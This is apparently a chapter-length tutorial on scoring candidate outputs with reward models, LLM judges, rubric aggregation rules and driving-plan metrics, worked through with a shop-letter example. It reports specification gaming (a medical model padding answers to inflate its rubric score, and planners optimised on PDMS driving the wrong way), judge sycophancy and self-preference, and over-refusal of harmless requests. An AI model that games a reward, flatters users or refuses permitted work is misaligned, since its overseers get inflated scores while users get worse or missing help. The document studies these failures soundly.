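The comparisons record what people chose but not why. If the more considerate letters in the data also tend to be longer, the model can reduce its loss by rewarding length, and nothing in the formula corrects this mistake.

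### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI combined written criteria with learned weights. They wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely and answer harmless ones, but had found it hard to explain this to human annotators. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries.

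The team divided the desired behaviour into small statements, called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". A language model answered yes or no to each one, and the system used the probability of "yes" as a feature. It combined these probabilities into broader features, such as the probability that the whole reply counted as "ideal". A weighted sum of 18 to 23 features then adjusted the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness.

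The team didn't choose the weights by hand. For each of 6,700 prompts, they generated four replies whose correct order followed from the written rules, for example a perfect refusal, two judgmental or illogical refusals, and a reply with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights by minimising a hinge loss,

max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

where *R* is a reply's total score. The loss is zero only when the better reply leads by at least one point.

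The shop could use the same method. Suppose an ordinary reward model gives a kind letter 1.0 and a more detailed letter that blames the customer 1.5. The judge assigns "the letter blames the customer" a probability of 0.05 for the kind letter and 0.90 for the blaming one. With a weight of zero, the blaming letter leads by 0.5 and the loss is 1.5. A weight of −1 changes the totals to 0.95 and 0.60, which puts the letters in the right order but leaves a loss of 0.65. With a weight of −2, the totals are 0.90 and −0.30, and the loss is zero.

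Because there were so few weights, a laptop could fit them in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts for each type of response would have been enough. People labeled only 518 replies, which the team used to refine the judge's prompts. The quality of the judge mattered much more, since the smallest model was right on 44% of these labels and the largest on 94%.

Mu and colleagues used the combined score to train chatbots, not to pick among finished replies. In a human evaluation, the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. A chatbot trained on human safety comparisons avoided all unsafe content, but avoided needless refusals in only 84.7% of cases. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test because the comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals. A reader can check written rules for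 such a gap, but a gap in a large set of comparisons may only become apparent after training.

### Measured biases of judges and reward models

Judges and reward models sometimes respond to features unrelated to quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish this bias from ordinary error, such as giving the square root of 36 as 7. A biased judge might accept a wrong answer because the answer cites an invented book.

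To measure each of 12 types of bias separately, Zhou and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers with human preferences for each type and added a misleading feature, such as a false citation, attractive formatting or a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. They used a strong model to remove pairs in which the edit had changed which answer was better, and counted only pairs that the judge had got right before the edit. They found substantial biases both in judges that write verdicts and in reward models, though the pattern varied between models.

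Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked more closely at five open-weight reward models, four recent and one older. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct one of about 170 and a padded correct one of about 480. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to prevent this, favoured shorter answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

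All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the team added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. For the shop, this could mean that a letter saying the kettle will probably arrive on Friday scores lower than one that promises Friday, even if the courier can't guarantee it.

The models also sometimes preferred wrong answers that the user had suggested. Fein and colleagues tested this on questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly, and the models preferred the reply that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. All five models also scored text somewhat higher or lower when it resembled the writing of particular language models, though the average correlation was only about 0.1.

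Position affects both kinds of scorer. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the answer shown first in 21 of 29 tasks. The tendency was weaker in GPT-4.1-mini and could have been chance. Fein and colleagues found that the reward models' results on multiple-choice questions varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct answer. A reward model that scores one letter at a time can't favour a letter for being shown first, but it could still favour whichever option a letter lists first.

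Judges differ in strictness and can favour their own writing. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared several judges' ratings of several models' answers. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its own answers 0.41 points above the judges' average and every other model's answers below it. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. A judge's general strictness and its bias for or against a model matter when the candidates come from different models, but if all the shop's letters come from one model, they affect every letter about equally and hardly change the ranking.

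### What reduces the biases

Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels much of its preference for the first position. Using a judge from a different model family avoids direct self-preference. Telling the judge to be fair is less reliable. Tripathi and colleagues instructed their judges not to be influenced by length or position, but the judges still favoured elaborate answers.

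Fein and colleagues edited the reward models themselves. To find a direction for length, they averaged a model's internal activations for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short ones. They then removed the part of each new activation that lay along this direction before the model computed a score. This reduced length bias both in models that favoured padding and in models that penalised it. A similar edit reduced the bias against uncertainty in all five models, and another reduced the effect of position in three. Accuracy on a general test fell by less than one percentage point.

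The team also tested the length edit on best-of-64 selection. On new maths questions, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length had caused few of the wrong choices in this test, so removing its influence couldn't help much.

The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right. Similarly, a considerate letter often accepts the customer's account of events, so a correction that removes all agreement would also remove some of the consideration.

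Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how a generator optimized to score well may shift from a corrected feature, such as length, to an uncorrected one, such as confidence. It also reports that some earlier attempts to remove length bias during training lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Zhou and colleagues reduced several biases at once by training judges on worse answers with misleading features added, and the judges kept most of their general ability.

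*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style with simple counts, such as the number of characters and paragraph breaks. To check whether a correction is needed, the shop could plot these counts against its scores for a hundred letters. A strong relationship shows which letters a person should read, but it doesn't prove bias, since some long letters are better.

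### Choosing between the methods

| | Hand-written measure | Criteria and a judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | A few labelled examples to test it | A rubric, and labelled examples to test the judge | Many comparisons |
| **Cost of scoring** | Almost none | One model call per criterion and repeat | One pass through the model |
| **Readable reasons** | The whole formula | A verdict on each criterion | Only a number |
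| **Unfamiliar candidates** | Counts the same features, whether or not they still matter | Can often apply the criteria to new wording | Unpredictable far from its training data |

Scoring sixteen letters on five criteria, three times each, takes 240 calls to a judge, compared with sixteen passes through a reward model. Smaller judges can reduce the difference in computing time. Xie and colleagues scored answers during training with their classifier, built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It took less than a tenth of the judging time of an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, and the model trained with it reached a higher rubric score (0.64 against 0.59). But the classifier needed labelled training data, which a prompted judge doesn't need.

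Kwok and colleagues argue that reward models are limited by their training data and often fail in new fields. A shop that trained a reward model on letters about kettles would have little reason to trust it on letters about a recalled heater that had burned someone. A judge using written criteria could apply most of them to both kinds of letter, though someone would need to add one about the injury. Written criteria are also easier to change when policy changes. If the shop decides to stop offering a dispatch date, it can delete a line from the rubric, whereas a reward model may need training on new comparisons to remove the old preference.

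A judge with a short rubric is therefore usually the easiest way to start scoring how considerate a letter is, with program checks for anything a program can count. A reward model becomes more attractive when the shop has thousands of similar letters to score and a large record of which ones people chose, particularly if staff can recognise a considerate letter more easily than they can say what makes it considerate.

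## Combining several scores into one ranking

A letter has to meet several soft requirements, so the shop needs an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one ranking. The rule determines how much success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. Two rules can therefore rank the same letters differently even when all the judge's verdicts are correct.

Suppose the shop checks replies to the kettle customer against five criteria. The critical criterion, with a weight of 4, is that the reply says what the shop will do about the broken kettle. The other four are easy to meet and have a weight of 2 each: the reply thanks the customer, apologises, quotes the order number, and ends with a staff member's name. Reply A says a new kettle will ship tomorrow and apologises, but omits the other three. Reply B meets all four easy criteria but never says what the shop will do.

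### Weighted sums

The most common rule is the weighted sum,

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. (sᵢ can also be the judge's probability of "yes".) Reply A scores 6/12 and reply B scores 8/12, so the shop would send the reply that doesn't answer the customer.

B wins because the three courtesies that A lacks are worth 6 points and the critical criterion is worth only 4. If the critical weight were w, A would have w + 2 points against B's 8, so A would win only if w were above 6. A reply that met only the critical criterion would need w above 8 to beat B. To rule out compensation, the critical weight has to exceed all the others combined, as in Gerevini and Long's planning example. This threshold rises as the rubric grows, and with thirty easy criteria of weight 2 it would be 60.

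The shop often wants strength on one criterion to make up for weakness on another. A slightly longer letter may be worth sending if it is much friendlier, and a sum can reflect that. A sum also limits the damage from a single mistake by the judge. If the judge wrongly fails A on the critical criterion, A loses 4 points but keeps 2.

The shop can fit the weights to data instead of choosing them itself, as OpenAI did for its rule-based rewards. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model to preferences over rubric dimensions and interprets the coefficients as the rates at which the model trades one dimension for another. Someone at the shop could see from such coefficients that three courtesies count for more than an answer, but the fit only reproduces the preferences in the data.

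### Gates

A gate multiplies the sum by zero when a reply fails the critical criterion:

score = gate × (weighted sum of the other criteria)

Reply A now scores 1 × 2/8 = 0.25. Reply B scores 0 × 8/8 = 0, and adding courtesies cannot raise its score. One widely used score for driving plans is also a gated sum.

However, a gate makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge wrongly fails A, A's score drops to zero and the shop discards its only useful reply. If the judge wrongly passes B, B scores 1.00 and wins easily. Errors also accumulate across several gates. Xie and colleagues agreed with about 91% of the GPT-4o verdicts they checked. If a judge were right that often on each of five independent gates, a reply that deserved to pass all five would do so only 62% of the time.

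Some criteria only make sense if another one holds. For example, a medical answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gates between such criteria. They trained two language models with different aggregation rules and tested them on three benchmarks. With hard gates, which remove all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails, the average scores were 64.0 and 64.1, compared with 66.4 and 66.6 for a plain weighted sum. They argue that hard gates are brittle when the judge is noisy.

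Their alternative is a soft gate. For a criterion i with one prerequisite j, the adjusted probability is

qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λ)

where pᵢ is the judge's probability that the reply meets criterion i, qⱼ is the adjusted probability for the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. They set it to 0 for criteria that apply only in some situations, such as a penalty for omitting a caveat, which matters only if the answer gives medical advice. With λ = 1 the rule becomes the ordinary sum, and with λ = 0 and yes-or-no verdicts it becomes a hard gate.

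Suppose the critical criterion is a strong prerequisite for the four courtesies. The judge gives a probability of only 0.4 that A says what the shop will do, and its other judgements are clear. A hard gate with a cut-off at 0.5 would reject A. Under the soft gate, A's apology keeps 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% of its credit, and A scores (4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.52)/12 = 0.22. If the judge gives B a probability of 0.05 on the critical criterion, each of B's courtesies keeps 24% of its credit and B scores 0.18, so A still ranks above B.

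Models trained with soft gates averaged 72.6 and 73.9 on the same benchmarks. These are training results, so they don't show how well soft gates select among finished replies. The method also needs a dependency map for every rubric.

An output that fails a veto check can still outrank one that passes. In *OG-Rank* (2025), a judge scores an output from −3 to 3 on each of five rubrics, including safety and format. Failing a veto check sets that rubric's score to −3, but the system still adds the five scores together. With equal weights, an output that failed the safety veto and scored 3 on everything else would total 9. A safe output that scored 3 for safety and 1 on each of the others would total 7 and rank lower.

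### Strict priority

Under a strict priority order, the shop compares replies on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break a tie. Reply A beats reply B on the first criterion, so the courtesies are not compared. Unlike a gate, the order still ranks the replies if they all fail the critical criterion, so it suits requirements such as answering a Welsh customer in Welsh.

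The rule works badly with fine-grained scores, because exact ties almost never happen. If the judge gives two replies 0.91 and 0.90 on the first criterion, the first reply wins even if it is far worse on everything else. If the shop treats differences below 0.05 as ties, the outcome can depend on which pairs it compares. With scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, the second ties with both others, but the third beats the first. Sorting scores into fixed bands avoids this, although two nearly equal scores can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

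*SPA* (2025) applies strict priority to training, with harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. It concludes that fully optimising the first goal before starting on the second isn't feasible when fine-tuning a language model, so it approximates that order with selected preference pairs. Strict priority is much simpler to apply when ranking finished candidates, since a program only has to sort a list.

The shop can also tell the judge which criterion takes priority and let it combine the criteria itself. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that takes written principles as input. On the hard part of a benchmark, where the correct answer may be the less elaborate one, the model did much better when the principle put accuracy above length than when it gave them equal importance. This shows that the model can follow a stated priority. It doesn't show that the priority is always right, because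 the benchmark itself rewards accuracy over elaboration.

### The minimum and other T-norms

Another rule gives each candidate the score of its worst criterion:

score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

If the minimum is taken over yes-or-no verdicts, A and B both score 0, because each fails at least one criterion. With probabilities, B could win, which would be worse for the shop than a tie. This happens if A's lowest score is 0.02 for the missing order number and B's is 0.05 for the missing answer. Because the minimum ignores weights, it suits criteria that are all necessary, but not a mix of critical and optional ones.

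The minimum and the product are both T-norms, functions that extend the logical "and" to degrees between 0 and 1. All T-norms agree when every score is 0 or 1, but they can differ greatly in between. If a plan scores 0.9 on each of ten constraints, the minimum is 0.9 and the product is 0.35. If the constraints are independent, the product can be read as the probability of meeting all ten, and it falls as more constraints are added. The minimum doesn't fall just because there are more constraints, but it can't distinguish a plan with one weak point from a plan that is equally weak everywhere.

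*Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier* (Shao, You and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum to guide a search for plans. A language model proposes next steps, and a program rejects those that break the rules of the task. For each goal, such as staying within the budget, a partial plan's value is the best result that any finished plan built from it has achieved. The partial plan's overall score is the lowest of these values, and the search continues from the highest-scoring partial plans. For example, a half-finished itinerary with 0.9 for budget and 0.3 for choice of restaurants scores 0.3, while one with 0.6 for both scores 0.6. Their sums are equal, but the second is more likely to meet both goals.

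Shao and colleagues compared this search with one where the language model rated its own partial plans. In a puzzle about choosing ten coloured blocks with the highest total value, DeepSeek-V3 found the best answer in 72% of cases, up from 8%. On a travel-planning benchmark, the share of plans that met every requirement rose from 11% to 16% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 11% to 22% with GPT-4o-mini. On some number puzzles, GPT-4o did better when it rated its own partial plans. The new search also used program checks and learned values, and no experiment replaced the minimum with another rule, so the gains can't be credited to the minimum alone.

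### Groups that must hold together

A compromise between the sum and the minimum is to divide the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only when a reply meets everything in it:

score = Σ Wₖ × (product of the sᵢ in group k) / Σ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of group k. The shop might put the critical criterion and the apology in one group, and the thanks, order number and staff name in another. Each group then has a weight of 6. Reply A meets every criterion in the first group and reply B meets every criterion in the second, so they tie at 6/12. Grouping removes B's lead, but B's score in the second group still makes up for its failure in the first.

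The outcome also depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the shop moved the order number into the first group, A would complete neither group and score 0, while B would score 4/12 for the thanks and the name. A group should therefore contain only the criteria a reply needs to do one job.

Grouping criteria, so that a reply earns the group's weight only if it meets all of them, changes how much a generator gains by improving on one criterion. If a reply meets each criterion independently with probability pᵢ, the expected gain per unit increase in one criterion's probability is the group's share of the total weight times the product of the other probabilities in the group. In a group of three, this gain is 81% of the group's share when the other two probabilities are each 0.9, and 4% when they are each 0.2. Under a weighted sum, the gain is the same in both cases.

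### Keeping undominated candidates

All of these rules require the shop to decide how important each criterion is. It can postpone that decision by removing only dominated replies. One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A answers the customer and B has three courtesies that A lacks. Both would dominate a third reply that only apologised, so the shop could delete that reply without choosing any weights.

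The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. The dominance test uses only the order of scores on each criterion, so stretching or shifting a scale doesn't affect it. It also never removes the candidate with the highest weighted sum when all the weights are positive, since any candidate that dominated it would have a higher sum.

The test removes few candidates when there are many criteria. If sixteen candidates had continuous scores that were unrelated across criteria, about three would remain on average with two criteria, and about twelve with five. Real scores are often correlated, so fewer usually remain. Someone still has to choose among the remaining candidates, so the method is most useful for making a shortlist.

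The rules treat the two replies as follows:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | What can make up for missing the critical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6/12 | 8/12 | Any other criteria with enough weight |
| Gate × weighted sum | 2/8 | 0 | Nothing |
| Strict priority | First | Second | Nothing |
| Minimum, yes-or-no verdicts | 0 | 0 | Nothing, but missing an easy criterion is just as bad |
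| Two groups of weight 6 | 6/12 | 6/12 | Completing another group |
| Undominated candidates | Kept | Kept | The rule makes no trade-offs |

### Training on a summed medical rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a language model learns from a score that lets strength on some criteria offset weakness on others. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, typically with about thirty criteria, and the weighted sum of its verdicts was the reward.

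The model received two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

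The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an answer shouldn't bury a referral in text that might distract a parent from seeking care. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judge models from different families also chose the untrained model's medical answers more often. The first chose them in 66% of the pairs it decided, and the second in 94%.

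The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which removes all credit for the group under a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. The judge gives each group one verdict, and the reward is still a weighted sum of those verdicts.

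Training with ProRubric gave a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8. Both were better than with the summed rubric, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. On the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the summed rubric. The study attributes the remaining loss under ProRubric to adding scores across groups, because extra material can still earn credit in another group.

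#### Testing the score with edits

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before they trained anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that resembled a trained model's habits, and recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
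| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, name one extra item, and still score higher. ProRubric penalized a needless test heavily but deducted only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. Grouping the criteria would not be enough to fix a score that behaved this way.

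The shop could easily repeat this test by taking twenty good letters, deleting the sentence about what will happen next from each, adding a few courtesies, and checking whether the scores fall.

#### What the controls rule out

The study also changed one part of the training at a time. All of these results are for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
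| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
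| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length wasn't the main cause. The penalty for moving away from the untrained model protected appropriateness mostly by preventing the model from learning. Tripling the weights of critical criteria didn't help either, because missing one then lowers the score only as much as missing three ordinary criteria of the same original weight, and in a rubric with thirty criteria, a model can make up that loss by meeting others.

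Changing only the aggregation helped, but strict grouping wasn't essential. Having a judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 worked about as well as ProRubric, as did giving partial credit for each group. None of these versions scores every criterion separately and adds up the results. But in science, an overall score or verbatim grouping recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten groups did better.

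The effect of summing varied by subject. On a common set of appropriateness criteria, training on a sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. On a test of research questions that rewards breadth, the summed rubric gave slightly better results than ProRubric. A researcher may want a list of loosely related facts, which would be a fault in an answer to a worried parent.

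The appropriateness scores come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from doctors. On a separate set of medical answers, it scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, though using another model to write them changed appropriateness by less than two points. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna mostly chose the untrained model's.

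This evidence comes from training rather than best-of-N. Over 300 training steps, a model can learn to write answers full of easy points that it would rarely have produced before. Best-of-N can only pick from answers the generator already writes, so the same rubric may do much less harm when it ranks eight candidates. One control weakly supports this. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate a published set of answers, each with the highest rubric score of six attempts, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from the quality of whatever wrote those answers. The edit test applies more directly to selection because it measures the score itself. If adding an item's name earns seven points, a candidate that includes the name gets those points in best-of-N too.

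Other researchers have tried to reduce the problem without regrouping, for example with Rubric Dropout, which omits random criteria during training.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

Meeting a criterion has so far been worth exactly its weight, but with a judge's continuous scores it can be worth much more or less. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the log-probability score from the previous section, log P(Yes) − log P(No), and defines a criterion's gain as the average score of candidates that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A judge may be much more confident about whether a letter quotes the order number than about whether it is kind, so the first criterion has a larger gain. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain.

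Consider two letters and three equally weighted criteria:

| | Quotes the order number | Is kind | Explains what happens next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind letter | −6 | +4 | +5 | 1.00 |
| Curt letter | +12 | −4 | −4 | 1.33 |

The judge's verdicts are all correct, and the kind letter meets two criteria while the curt letter meets one. But the curt letter has the higher average score because the judge is so confident about the order number.

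Fan and colleagues split the difference between any two candidates' scores into three parts:

difference = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal is the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain. The gains here, 18, 8 and 9, average 11.67, and the kind letter meets one more of the three criteria than the curt letter, so the base signal is 11.67/3 = 3.89 in the kind letter's favour. The gain imbalance measures how the gains of the criteria that only one letter meets differ from the average gain, and here it is [(8 − 11.67) + (9 − 11.67) − (18 − 11.67)]/3 = −4.22. The residual measures how far individual scores differ from the judge's usual scores for that criterion, and here it is zero. The total is −0.33, so the curt letter ranks higher.

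The imbalance can also help. If the order number had been in the letter that met more criteria, the large gain would have widened that letter's lead. On PointRubric, a dataset with labels for each criterion, a Mistral-7B judge's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better candidate and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

Rescaling each criterion so that all gains are equal can make the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which a shop wouldn't normally have, and the share of candidate groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14%.

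Dividing each score by its criterion's gain equalises the gains but magnifies the residual errors unevenly. An error of 4 points becomes 4/18 = 0.22 for the order number and 4/8 = 0.5 for kindness. The criteria that are hardest for the judge to assess often have the smallest gains, so their errors grow the most.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also rescales each criterion before adding the scores, using lower and upper bounds from the current group of candidates. The rescaling is meant to let criteria with a narrow range of scores affect the ranking. That helps if the small differences reflect quality, but Fan and colleagues' result suggests checking first that they aren't mostly noise.

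### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' own remedy, dual-center clipping, limits how much any one score can count. It takes all the scores for the current group of candidates, across every criterion, and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster. It chooses the split that minimises the total distance between the scores and the median of their cluster. The two medians, c₋ and c₊, then become limits for every score x:

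clipped score = min(c₊, max(c₋, x))

For the two letters, the low cluster is −6, −4 and −4, with a median of −4, and the high cluster is 4, 5 and 12, with a median of 5. Clipping scores to these limits gives the kind letter −4, 4 and 5, which average 1.67. The curt letter gets 5, −4 and −4, which average −1, so the kind letter now wins. Scores between the limits keep their differences, so clipping produces fewer ties than yes-or-no verdicts do.

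Fan and colleagues tested the method with two judges on PointRubric and on RubricHub-6, which has six replies per prompt and 16 criteria. For best-of-N, what matters most is how often the top-scoring candidate is truly one of the best:

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Probabilities | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 87.05% | 89.93% | 90.17% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 72.21% | 71.68% | 73.63% |
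| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 96.16% | 96.64% | 97.36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 90.97% | 90.62% | 92.74% |

Clipping gave the best result each time, but changing the judge made a much larger difference. On RubricHub-6, using Qwen3.6-27B instead of Mistral-7B raised the result for raw scores by almost 19 points. Most of the benefit of clipping came from clipping high scores. Across both judges and datasets, clipping only high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups exactly right, and clipping low scores as well raised that to 1,007.

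In these tests, the better candidate is the one that meets more criteria, so reply B, with its four courtesies, counts as better than reply A. Clipping can therefore make a score match the checklist more closely, but it can't correct a checklist that gives too much credit for courtesies.

Adding importance weights doesn't reliably fix the scores either. Fan and colleagues compared equal weights with PointRubric's official ones, which give hard criteria three times the weight of soft ones, and measured how well each reproduced the official ranking. Of ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights lowered the share of exactly correct rankings in four and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from labelled examples raised the share in nine, though Fan and colleagues warn that such weights can overfit.

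## Scoring the plans of vehicles and robots

The quality of a driving plan depends on what happens when the car follows it, whereas a judge can score a letter by reading it. A planner therefore proposes several trajectories, predicts the result of each, scores those results, starts following the best trajectory, and plans again a moment later with new information.

*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind for cars. From camera images and the car's own motion, one network proposes 64 trajectories, each a list of eight positions and headings for the next four seconds. A second network estimates whether each trajectory would cause a collision, leave the road, make good progress and so on. A fixed formula combines these estimates into a score, and the planner picks the trajectory with the highest score. The second network has to estimate these results because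 an exact check would require the future positions of other road users.

In training and testing, recordings provide those positions. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, moves the other vehicles as they moved in the recording and simulates how the car responds to its plan. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a controller steers a simple model of the car towards the planned positions, and the benchmark scores the resulting motion rather than the plan itself.

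A bad plan can therefore get a high score either because the prediction is wrong or because the formula gives the wrong number to a correct prediction.

### The Predictive Driver Model Score

NAVSIM's original formula is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it does, except that hitting a static object gives 0.5.
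- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it doesn't.
- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1 and compares the car's progress along its route with that of a reference plan.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

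NC and DAC are gates, and the other three terms form a weighted average. Suppose a parked van blocks half the lane and the planner has three trajectories, with invented values:

| Trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait, then pass the van slowly | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 9.50/12 = 0.79 |
| B: swerve sharply around the van | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 9.75/12 = 0.81 |
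| C: pass the van on the pavement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Trajectory C scores zero because it leaves the road, however fast and smooth it may be. NAVSIM also sets the progress of such a trajectory to zero. Trajectory B narrowly beats A because comfort is worth 2 points and progress is worth 5, so an uncomfortable plan wins if it gains more than 0.4 in progress. A car that safely stands still gets 7/12, or 0.58, because progress is only a soft requirement for this score, whereas the truck that stayed in its depot had an invalid plan.

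The extended version, EPDMS, has two more gates and divides the softer requirements differently:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

The new gates are for driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) fails if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds, not counting intersections. History comfort (HC) joins the simulated motion to the car's recent motion, so that a jolt at the start of a new plan counts. Extended comfort (EC) fails if the motion from two consecutive plans differs too much, so it can't be computed from a single trajectory.

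### What happens when planners optimise the score

The original benchmark also measures driving direction, but gives it no weight in PDMS. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this omission in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. They took trajectories that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speeds. This gave them 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which one trajectory went the wrong way. Both trajectories in each pair passed the gates, made almost the same progress, and had identical comfort and time-to-collision scores.

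The wrong-way trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. Making direction a gate would have lowered their scores by a mean of 0.797, while adding it to the weighted average would have lowered them much less.

Because the team matched the pairs on everything else, this test shows that PDMS can fail to penalise wrong-way driving, but not how often planners drive that way. To measure the frequency, Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after optimisation. Most of the planners first learned to imitate human drivers, and their developers then trained them with reinforcement learning on PDMS or a similar reward. DiffusionDrive's two versions also differ in other ways, and GTRS-Dense learned to predict scores instead of using reinforcement learning. Heading jitter adds up the changes in how sharply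 the planned path turns, so a higher value means a wobblier plan.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction score | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 to v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
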